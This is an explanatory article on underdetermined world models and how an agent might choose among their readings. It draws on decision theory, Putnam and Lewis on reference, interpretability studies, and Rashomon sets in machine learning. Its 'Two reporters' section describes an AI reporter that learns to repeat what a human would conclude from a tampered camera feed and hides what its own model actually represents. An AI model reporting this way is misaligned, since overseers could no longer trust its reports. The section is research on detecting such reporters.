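# Should an agent reject an underdetermined world model or treat its interpretations as ambiguity?

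## World models, readings and what it means to be underdetermined

A world model is a description of the world that an agent (a person, an organisation or a computer program) uses to predict what it will observe and what its acts will bring about. A reading of the model is one complete way of filling it in or translating it so that every act gets a definite value. A model is underdetermined when it fits all the evidence but still has several incompatible readings. This does no harm if the same act is best on every reading. When the readings favour different acts, the agent needs some way of choosing. It can discard the model and rely on another that it finds less credible, average over the readings, or choose the act with the highest value on its worst reading, a policy that decision theorists call maximin.

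### From a model to a choice

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for anything from a learned simulator to a program that generates video. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses a definition that covers all of these: a learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A model of the atmosphere, for example, needs to include only what is relevant to the weather. Zhu also distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observation alone, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions.

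An agent that has to choose between actions needs to predict what each one would lead to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) therefore define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that the environment moves from one state to another when the agent takes a given action. They prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, because an observer could reconstruct it from the agent's choices. The observer gives the agent goals of the form "achieve this or achieve that". The option the agent pursues shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and the observer can estimate the probabilities from enough of these choices. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability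 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though the model an observer can recover from randomised agents is less accurate. An agent can therefore have an underdetermined world model even if its designers never gave it an explicit one.

Turning predictions into a choice takes two more ingredients. A credence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a hypothesis. A utility is a number that expresses how much the agent values an outcome. Its zero and its unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The expected utility of an act g, which leads to outcome x₁ in circumstances E₁, to x₂ in circumstances E₂ and so on, is

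EU(g) = p(E₁)·u(x₁) + p(E₂)·u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)·u(xₙ)

where p is the agent's credence and u its utility. On the standard theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out along with its rivals, a rational agent prefers the act for which this sum is largest. The stock example is a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg, possibly rotten, into an omelet. Put a large omelet at 10, a small one at 6 and a ruined one at 0. If the cook's credence that the egg is fresh is 0.9, cracking it has an expected utility of 9 against 6 for leaving it out.

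The sum needs a number for every term. In an underdetermined model, some of those numbers are missing or have more than one candidate, which can happen in different ways.

### Gaps, rivals and uncertain matches

The simplest case is a model that leaves out part of the world. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that even a very capable agent can have one. In their result the error in a reconstructed probability is at most

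√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the transition, n is the number of sub-goals that the agent can complete in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Take a flawless agent (δ = 0) that can chain 51 sub-goals. For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1. For one that happens once in a hundred times, it is at most about 0.02, which is twice the true probability. The agent's competence is therefore compatible with its having learned nothing about the rare event, not even that it can happen. If the value of an act turns on that event, the model has as many readings as there are ways of filling the gap. Such a model is an incomplete hypothesis, one that constrains part of the world and leaves the rest open, and it may be perfectly accurate about the part it covers.

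An agent can also have several models that fit the same observations but differ on the effects of acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, children who play violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or a third factor such as neglect at home may cause both. All three explanations predict the same correlation, but they differ on which interventions would work. A ban on the games reduces aggression only if the games cause it, and help for neglected children works only if neglect is the cause. A purely passive model in Zhu's sense would contain the correlation but no information for choosing between the explanations. One can then treat the correlation as the common model and each causal explanation as a reading of it.

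Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination. It may be transient, when the evidence so far is too thin to separate the candidates, or permanent, when no possible evidence would separate them. They distinguish it from the problem of what to give up after a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and postulated an eighth planet, Neptune, which they found in 1846. The same move failed for Mercury, whose orbit was explained only by Einstein's theory. An underdetermined model in the present sense has failed no prediction, so the case for discarding it is harder to state. The agent would be giving up its best predictor because of a question that the predictions leave open.

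In the last case, the agent has a single model that can predict everything it will observe, but it still cannot say what its acts are worth, because the things it values can be matched to parts of the model in more than one way. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) traces this difficulty to people mostly valuing things they infer and never observe directly. For instance, they want strangers to be happy, and they want a smiling person to actually be happy. These are hidden variables in a person's own model. Someone else's model, or the same person's model after an improvement, may contain nothing that matches them. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. Even where a match exists, there may be no agreed way to say what it is.

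Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives a more ordinary example. People speak of depression as if it were one underlying condition, but many psychologists consider it a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. If a helper's model contains only the symptoms and their links, it has no single variable for depression that the helper could try to reduce. Demski distinguishes this problem from a failure of identifiability, in which many possibilities remain consistent with the data no matter how much is collected. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Even a perfect record of what someone wants, in that person's own terms, would still have to be translated into the helper's terms.

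In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) tried to automate the translation of an agent's goal from one world model to another. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, then learns that the corridor has five squares. Its goal is defined only for the old squares, so it needs a map from the new model to the old one. De Blanc required the map to depend on the structure of the two models and not on their states' labels. He searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, under which each model's movements and observations most closely matched the other's. The best result of ten runs mapped the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one. It mapped the middle square of the five to the second old square with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496.

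The split made no difference to this agent because it cared only about the right-hand end. If it had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four old squares, the same map would give the new middle square a utility of 0.496, as though standing there satisfied about half of the goal. Nothing about the corridor supports that figure over counting the square fully or not at all. The probabilities came from a fitting procedure, and using them as weights averages over the readings without an argument for doing so. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and as a starting point for work on the subject.

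Whether two possibilities are rival models or readings of one model is partly a matter of how we choose to classify them. De Blanc suggests that one might want to drop the distinction between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. But the classification affects how the agent assigns credences. If the agent counts the possibilities as separate hypotheses, it will normally give each a credence, and the standard theory then applies. If it counts them as readings of one hypothesis, only the hypothesis as a whole has a credence, and how that credence bears on the readings is still an open question.

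### Risk, ambiguity and indeterminacy

Economists distinguish kinds of uncertainty that a single credence does not capture. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, uses a scheme by Hansen and Marinacci with three categories. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes given one fully specified probability distribution. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which distribution in a set is correct, assuming one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that the correct distribution lies outside the set.

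The standard illustration of ambiguity comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first implies that black has a probability below 1/3. The second implies that "red or yellow" has a probability below 2/3, so black has a probability above 1/3. Ellsberg stressed that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people who make them have no wish to change them. A natural way to represent these people is with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions used in place of a single distribution. For the urn, it would contain every distribution that gives red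 a probability of 1/3.

Misspecification is a deeper problem, and arguably the normal condition of anyone who uses models. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, compare the correct model to the phoenix of an old libretto, which everyone says exists and nobody can locate. A decision maker who takes this seriously worries about what happens if every model on the list is wrong. That worry calls for different precautions than a model with two readings, one of which may be exactly right.

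Economists who speak of ambiguity still assume that there is a correct answer. According to Formenti, an agent facing ambiguity accepts that the right kind of further information would lead its beliefs to settle on one member of the set. Philosophers have studied cases in which no information would do this, because no fact determines the answer. They call this indeterminacy.

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) uses a thought experiment from Peter van Inwagen. A person called Alpha enters a machine, the Cabinet, and a person called Omega comes out. The machine disrupts its occupant just enough that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about his own good. Before he enters, a broker offers him an investment that will give Omega a fortune in return for a small payment now. Williams gives investing a value of +100 if Alpha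 is Omega and −100 if he is not, and gives refusing a value of +10 if he is and −90 if he is not.

Suppose instead that the machine has an even chance of killing its occupant and replacing him with somebody else. Investing then has an expected utility of 0 and refusing has one of −40, so Alpha should invest. In the original Cabinet the four values are the same, but Alpha has no probabilities to multiply them by, because he believes that nothing settles whether he is Omega. Writing 0.5 above each column would misrepresent this belief as an even chance that he is. Williams develops a theory on which Alpha may reasonably invest on one occasion and refuse on another, with nothing changed in between. He offers it as a view worth exploring and does not claim to have refuted every alternative.

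A rule that makes sense for ambiguity may not make sense for indeterminacy, though the two are easy to confuse because their tables look alike. When a fact is unknown, caution protects the agent against a way the world may actually be, but it is less clear what caution protects against when there is no fact. Spending resources on further evidence also makes sense only if there is something to discover.

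### The twins

An example shows how far the possible responses can diverge. An agent has to treat a patient called Eva. It gives credence 0.9 to its best model of the situation, M, which contains twins, x and y, who are alike in every respect that could show which of them is Eva. On reading 1 Eva is x, and on reading 2 she is y. The agent gives credence 0.1 to a rival model, N, which has only one reading. It can give x a full dose of a drug (act a), give each twin half a dose (act b), give y a full dose (act c), or give x a large dose and y a small one (act d).

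| Act | M, reading 1 | M, reading 2 | N | M and N weighted, reading 1 | M and N weighted, reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: full dose to x | 100 | −20 | 10 | 91 | −17 |
| b: half dose to each | 30 | 30 | 20 | 29 | 29 |
| c: full dose to y | 0 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 59 |
| d: large dose to x, small to y | 70 | 5 | 15 | 64.5 | 6 |

The last two columns weight each model's value by its credence and add the results. For act a on reading 1, the sum is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. The values for x and y are not mirror images because the twins are not interchangeable in every way. For example, the twins could be in different hospitals, and x's hospital could stock a stronger drug, which would do Eva more good and a healthy twin more harm.

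The agent is uncertain between M and N in the ordinary way and has a credence in each. It has no credences over the two readings of M, and the story allows two explanations for this. There may be a record identifying Eva that the agent has not seen. Then there is a fact about who Eva is, and the agent is like someone betting on Ellsberg's black balls. Or "Eva" may be just a name in an instruction, written by a doctor who did not know that there were two girls. Then there may be no fact about which girl the instruction meant, and the agent is closer to Alpha outside the Cabinet.

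Four rules applied to the same table pick four different acts. Discarding M and acting on N alone picks c. Averaging the two readings with equal weights picks a. Maximin picks b. Minimax regret picks d, since it measures how far each act falls short of the best available act under each reading and selects the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.

In the table, act a is best on reading 1 and act c is best on reading 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosopher Susanna Rinard to interpret ambiguity as indeterminacy. On that view, an act is determinately permissible if every candidate probability function permits it, determinately impermissible if every one forbids it, and otherwise indeterminate in status. If each reading of M counts as a candidate, the status of both a and c is indeterminate. Act b, the maximin choice, and act d, the minimax regret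 choice, are determinately impermissible because neither is best on either reading.

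## Which readings belong in the set

The table for Eva has two columns for model M because the story contains exactly two girls. Most models don't come with a list of possible readings, but every rule that keeps the model needs one. A list that is too short may omit the correct reading. If the list is too long, averaging gives weight to absurd readings, and just one of them can determine the choice under maximin. An argument from the philosophy of language suggests that the full list is always far too long.

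### Shuffling the objects

In a world that contains only a cat, a mat and a cherry, the cat is on the mat and nothing else is on anything. On the ordinary reading, each noun applies to its usual object, and "is on" applies only to the pair (cat, mat). We can get another reading by shuffling the objects throughout the ordinary reading, so that the cherry replaces the cat, the cat replaces the mat, and the mat replaces the cherry.

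| Word | Ordinary reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is on" | (cat, mat) | (cherry, cat) |

"A cat is on a mat" is true on the ordinary reading because (cat, mat) is in the last row. It is also true on the shuffled reading, which requires (cherry, cat), because that pair is in the same row. "A cherry is on a mat" is false on both readings, because it requires (cherry, mat) on the ordinary one and (mat, cat) on the shuffled one, and neither pair is in that row. The shuffle doesn't change how words such as "not", "and" and "every" combine simple sentences into longer ones, so every sentence keeps its truth value. Three objects can be ordered in six ways, which gives six readings, and twenty objects give more than two quintillion.

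This is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's permutation argument. *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents his own version, in which "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world. Putnam (1977) goes further in *Realism and Reason*, with a related argument against the idea that even a perfect theory might be false. If a consistent theory describes infinitely many things, and the world contains infinitely many, then logic guarantees a mathematical structure in which all the theory's sentences are true and which has exactly as many elements as the world has parts. Pairing each element with a part, and carrying the relations across, makes the theory true of the world, almost whatever the world is like. To the objection that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to use the word,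 Putnam replied that the word "causes" needs to be interpreted too.

A complete shuffle need not change what an agent does. If "is fed" moves along with everything else, it applies to the cherry exactly when someone feeds the cat, so an agent that wants "the cat is fed" to be true will feed the cat on either reading. The agent can go wrong when only some words move. If "cat" refers to the cherry while "is fed" keeps its ordinary sense, the agent will try to feed the cherry. Eva's case is similar, because her name can move from x to y while "full dose" and "recovers" keep their meanings. So the readings that matter for a decision are those that keep the agent's acts and observations fixed and vary what lies behind them.

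### Eligible meanings

The best-known reply, Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), distinguishes between a reading that makes a statement about reference come out true and one that meets the condition the statement describes. Suppose the condition is that "cat" must refer to what causes people to say "cat". A shuffled reading on which "cat" refers to cherries can make that sentence true by shuffling "causes" as well. But cherries do not cause people to say "cat", so the reading violates the condition. A sceptic can ask how the words in this reply get their meaning, and repeat the question after every answer. Lewis accepted that nobody wins that exchange, but he did not think a reply had to win it to be true.

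Lewis favoured a condition based on naturalness rather than causation. Most ways of classing things are arbitrary, but a few follow real similarities and differences in nature, and those classes are more eligible to be what a word means. Eligibility is a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, and the class of green things is less eligible than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* includes a mathematical example from Saul Kripke. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when the sum is below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever seen sums below 57, everything they have seen fits both operations. On Lewis's view, "plus" is the better reading because it is the more natural operation. *Lewis on magnetism* summarises the theory as saying that the correct interpretation of a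 language strikes the best balance between making true the sentences that speakers accept and giving their words natural referents.

Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky", and it does require nature to have divisions that don't depend on how anyone describes it. A physicalist like Lewis also has to count properties such as mass and charge as the most natural, although people had words for cats and stars long before they had words for these. Lewis answered that the correct reading is the best on balance, and that the chains of definition connecting cats to physics are long but far shorter than those for an arbitrary class. Nobody can write these chains out, so the standard is hard to apply. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* considers three repairs, including a "parochial" version of eligibility. An agent that acts on someone's behalf could manage with a parochial standard,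 since it needs to know what that person means and can leave open whether nature has the same divisions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers seem to think Lewis was right about the difference between meeting a condition and making a description of it true, though several have since defended more sophisticated versions of Putnam's argument. Putnam himself eventually rejected the argument. In a 2015 publication quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he wrote that "'Realism and Reason' was wrong."

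Even if Lewis's reply succeeds, it leaves more than one reading. He said that it is vague how truth should be weighed against eligibility, and he expected moderate indeterminacy to remain, with the surviving readings having much in common. His example is "mass" in Newton's physics, which has two candidate meanings, neither clearly better. In a footnote he granted that "rabbit" might almost as well mean "undetached rabbit parts". An agent told to feed the rabbit can ignore that difference, since feeding the rabbit feeds its parts, but an agent told to fetch exactly one can't, because one rabbit has many parts.

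### Why two translations can both fit

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came to a similar problem through the practical goal of translating an AI system's world model into terms that people use. He calls such a translation a correspondence, and each one gives a reading of the model. In notes he described as unfinished, he listed four explanations of how two different correspondences could both fit.

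Two readings may nearly agree. For example, two translations of "tree" might differ only over a few large shrubs. Listing both is useful only if one of the agent's available acts concerns the shrubs. An agent about to fell every tree in a garden should keep both, but an agent estimating the garden's shade can merge them.

A correspondence may also fit because the translation rule itself supplies the structure. With a complicated enough rule, one can read a chess game into the positions of raindrops on a window, but the game comes entirely from the rule. Christiano's sign of a bad correspondence is that it could fit a huge range of underlying models, which suggests testing the same method of translation on a model that plainly lacks the structure. If the method still succeeds, its success on the original model is no evidence that the structure is there, and the agent should drop the reading.

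In a large world, two correspondences can describe different places. Christiano's example is a pattern of dogs barking at cats, which may occur in many towns. An agent that cares about all dogs should use both correspondences and add up what happens in each place. They are competing readings only when the agent's goal is about one particular dog and the model does not show which town that dog lives in.

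Finally, the person's description may have a symmetry. Eva, an example from these notes, has a twin called Lyn. If swapping the twins changes nothing in the person's description, then for any correspondence that matches Eva to x and Lyn to y, there is another that matches Eva to y and Lyn to x. Both belong in the set, because nothing in the description favours either. The agent's model may still distinguish x from y, for instance by hospital. Christiano was content in such cases to present people with all the options, since he expected the options to be few and clearly separate.

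### Does richness leave only a few?

He also conjectured that good correspondences are scarce in general. People can see many faces in a cloud because a face in a cloud doesn't have to fit anything else. A translation that covers people, dogs and what the people say about the dogs has to get all of these right, along with the causal links between them. Two unrelated translations could both do this only by an extraordinary coincidence.

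Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out and where in the network each step happens, offers a partial test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like them when they altered its internal states. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

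XOR is closer to the cloud than to the dogs, so this does not refute the conjecture. If richness narrows the choice, networks with more to do should have fewer interpretations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on between one and six logical functions at once and found that the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. Widening the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five had the opposite effect, raising the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by one method and from 8 to 3,700 by the other. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. A large language model has far more to do than these networks but is also far bigger, and the experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

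Results from language models suggest that the problem persists but is often mild. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters contain structurally different circuits that can replace one another without changing the behaviour. In Christiano's terms these nearly agree, and an agent could treat them as one reading. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes comparing the computations that carry out an interpretation, because these are numerical and so have natural measures of distance. Such a measure could help to decide when two readings are close enough to merge. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which covers three families of pretrained language models, is less reassuring. Two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting its activity to zero and replacing it with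 activity from another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. The number of readings in the set therefore depends partly on the test that researchers use to admit them.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that a translation can supply its own structure. It studies maps between a network's internal states and the steps of an algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate and stretch. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, one can map any network perfectly onto any algorithm. They then tested nonlinear maps on language models with random, untrained weights. These models cannot work out who receives something in a sentence that names two people, but the maps still scored 100% on the standard test for that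 task, which swaps internal states between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

This is an experimental version of Putnam's argument, and the untrained network is the comparison model that exposes a bad translation. The study also gives some support to Christiano. As training went on, Sutter and colleagues could reach a perfect score with simpler and simpler maps, as one would expect if the structure were moving from the map into the network. A preference for simple maps would therefore exclude many bad readings. But they found no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Lewis left the same gap when he called his terms of trade vague.

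These studies all concern how a network computes its answers, whereas Christiano's conjecture is about what the parts of a model stand for in the world. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture on a model as rich as the ones he had in mind.

### Two reporters

The stakes are clearest in what Christiano calls eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what its world model contains. Suppose a system has learned to predict what a camera will record. Its designers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is there a cat in the room?", and train it on questions whose answers people know. At least two different reporters would do well in this training.

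Translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

Imitator: Answer(q, P(s | ω))

Here q is the question and ω is the video. P′(s′ | ω) is what the system's model implies about the state of the world, given the video, and P(s | ω) is what a careful person would conclude from the same video. The function c maps the system's states to the person's terms. The translator works out what is happening in the system's model and puts it into human language, whereas the imitator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

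Both reporters give the right answer when the video accurately shows the room. If someone tampers with the camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room, the translator answers "no" and the imitator answers "yes". The choice of reporter would therefore greatly affect how an agent ranks a plan that produces a real cat against one that produces a fake recording.

The imitator's answers depend on the system's model only through the video. If that model were replaced with any other that yields the same video, even one that represents only pixels, the answers would stay the same. The reporter itself supplies all the structure about cats and rooms, which makes the imitator a bad correspondence by Christiano's standard and excludes it from the set.

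It is hard to tell which kind of reporter training has produced, because a trained reporter is just a large set of numbers and both kinds give the same answers to the training questions. To run the replacement test, the designers would need two internal states that produce the same video but differ about the cat. They can stage some deceptions themselves, but a reporter may learn to spot those and still miss a kind that nobody has staged. Christiano also suspected that training would favour the imitator, because the correspondence c may be very complicated and the imitator doesn't need it, only a description of how people reason from what they see. He was not confident of this, since c might be simple.

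One remedy he considered relies on the idea that a good translation should be continuous. A small change to a real cat gives another real cat, and a small change to a faked video gives another fake, perhaps one with a visible flaw. The imitator breaks this pattern by reporting a perfect fake as a real cat and a slightly flawed one as a trick. He liked this approach but could not make it work, because it requires defining a "small change" inside the system's model, which is hard to do without already having a translation.

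### Values with nothing to match

The hidden variables at issue in *The Pointers Problem* are defined only within a person's own model. A helper that adopts that model takes on all its mistakes, but one that uses a better model may find nothing in it that matches what the person values, even if it can translate perfectly between the two.

Learning the values from evidence does not avoid this problem. Suppose the helper shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds where mass graves are in the news very low, but does not notice the killings in worlds where the news never covers them. The helper may conclude that people want atrocities kept quiet. Watching what people do is limited in a different way, because a person may care deeply about strangers their choices will never affect, and those choices then give no evidence of how much they care. Many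 different sets of values fit the same behaviour, and each gives its own reading of what the helper should do.

*The Pointers Problem* also suggests that a hidden variable does have a counterpart when it tracks a pattern that is useful for prediction. For example, you can learn something about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model would have a use for the pattern. This criterion resembles Lewis's eligibility, but it relies on usefulness for prediction instead of nature's own divisions, and it is easier to check. It is less helpful for deciding which of several useful patterns a person had in mind.

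Christiano was more optimistic about gaps of this sort. Suppose the system's model contains bacteria and the person's does not. A translation into the person's terms drops the bacteria, so Alice's cough looks like bad luck. He argued, tentatively, that events people do not understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people do understand, and those consequences survive translation. The person can still see that Alice is ill, even without seeing the cause. This argument helps when the better model contains more than the person's, but not when someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are none. That person's goal has no admissible reading, so there is nothing to average over or apply maximin to.

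## Evidence from machine learning that equally accurate models disagree

In machine learning, a developer can easily produce rival models that fit the same evidence by training the same system twice. Training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in a random order, and a setting called the seed determines both. Runs with different seeds usually produce different models, even with the same data and design. Developers have often treated these models as interchangeable when they score equally well on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) showed how differently such models can behave.

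### The same score from different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently in use. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, β, the number of people an infected person would infect each day, and D, the number of days the person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine little more than that difference. If the rate is 0.2, for example, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits, and so does a β of 0.45 with a D of 4. Under the standard equations, the first epidemic reaches 94% of the population, with 30% infected at the peak, while the second reaches 73%, with 12% infected at the peak. A health authority could not work out from the early curve alone how many hospital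 beds to prepare.

Much larger models behave the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs, changing only the seed. On ImageNet, the usual test collection, the copies scored 75.9%, give or take 0.11 percentage points. On stress tests, which use inputs unlike the training data, such as pixelated photographs, the spread between copies was up to about 24 times as large. Pairs of copies gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places.

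The study found a similar gap in language processing. It used five random seeds for the general training of BERT, a language model, and 20 for further training to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on that task, but their scores on a measure of reliance on gender stereotypes ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who looked only at the task score could have chosen a model from either end of the stereotype range. The study also reported cases in models that analyse retinal scans, classify skin photographs and predict kidney injury.

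More recent work suggests that the seed is only part of the explanation. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much the prices of S&P 500 shares swing (their volatility). They combined four network designs with three optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, and trained each of the twelve combinations 13 times. For 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, they found no statistically detectable difference in average error. They then gave different optimizers the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the models still ended up 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than repeated runs of either optimizer alone. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

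These differences affected decisions. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to rank shares and build portfolios, the portfolios earned similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs, but the amount of trading they required varied by up to 58%. Because trading costs money, an investor would have reason to care which of the equally accurate models produced the ranking.

### Measuring the disagreement

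Researchers call the collection of near-equal models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define it as

R = { g in H : acc(g) ≥ acc(g₀) − ε }

where H is the class of models under consideration, acc is accuracy on test data, g₀ is the best model in the class and ε is a margin that the researcher chooses. If the best model is right 80% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is right at least 79% of the time. Some researchers use a reference model that is merely good, or replace accuracy with another score.

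Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set give different answers for the same case. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of it. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one good model disagrees with the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single good model disagrees with it. In the following example, three models predict whether ten loan applicants would repay, and each is right about seven of them.

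| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Model A (reference) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Model B | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

B's predictions differ from A's for applicants 1 and 3, and C's differ from A's for applicants 1, 2, 9 and 10. At least one of the two models differs from A on five of the ten applicants, so ambiguity is 50%. C differs from A on four, the most of any single model, so discrepancy is 40%.

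This "ambiguity" is the share of predictions that are contested, not the kind of uncertainty that Ellsberg's urn illustrates. An agent that gave each of the three models a credence of exactly one third would face no ambiguity in the decision theorist's sense, but the share would still be 50%. The name "predictive ambiguity" distinguishes this share from that uncertainty. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for a third quantity, the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the models give a case.

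Models can disagree nearly as much on real data as in the example. Much of the research uses records connected with COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) summarises the results of Marx and colleagues, reporting that a model 1% less accurate than the reference could disagree with it on more than 17% of these predictions, and that 44% of the predictions depended on the choice of model. Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. On data about violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found them for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) found a different pattern in predictions of rearrest, where predictive ambiguity was 39% for African-Americans,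 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also found that both measures depend on what counts as a good model. The results changed when they required models to rank people well instead of giving probabilities that matched observed frequencies. The margin ε also matters, since widening it can add models but never remove them, so predictive ambiguity can never fall. Choosing a score and a margin therefore raises the same difficulty as deciding which readings to admit.

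*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in the set is generally intractable. Estimating how much the models disagree takes far fewer. For small decision trees, which classify a case through a short series of yes-or-no questions, an algorithm called TreeFarms can produce the complete set. On COMPAS data it found more than two million trees, with a predictive ambiguity of 0.52. Frohnapfel and colleagues reached 0.48 with only 500 trees, obtained by ordinary retraining.

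They got this result by varying the training data as well as the settings. In a test on artificial data, they made half the cases pure coin tosses, so good models should split evenly on them. Ten thousand trees trained on one fixed sample were too similar, so their predictions showed far too little disagreement. Two hundred trees, each trained on its own random resample of the data, came close to the right amount. A small set of models can still miss one that disagrees, so agreement within the set does not prove that all good models agree on a case. Missing one model matters little to someone who averages across hundreds, because it would barely change the mean, but it could change the choice made under a maximin rule.

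### What the remedies cost

Haghighat and colleagues compared several ways of getting one prediction from a Rashomon set. They trained many models of five kinds, kept the 25 with the lowest error on separate validation data, and repeated this with ten seeds on each of four datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to averaging the 25 predicted probabilities.

| Method | Income | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Moving home | Travel time |
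|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model at random for each case | −0.95% | −3.29% | −1.17% | −4.16% |
| Best model on validation data | +0.37% | +0.43% | −0.06% | +2.61% |
| Majority vote | +0.07% | +0.12% | −0.76% | −0.54% |
| Editing pairs of models until they agree | +0.28% | −0.73% | +0.99% | +2.58% |

Picking a model at random was the worst method on every dataset. Picking the one with the best validation record was at least as good as averaging on three of the four datasets and almost as good on the other. It was clearly better on travel times, which suggests that the 25 models differed more in accuracy there than the selection implied. Averaging is often a sensible default, but it includes the predictions of weak models along with those of strong ones. Picking the model with the best record, however, does not help an applicant whom a nearly identical model would have accepted.

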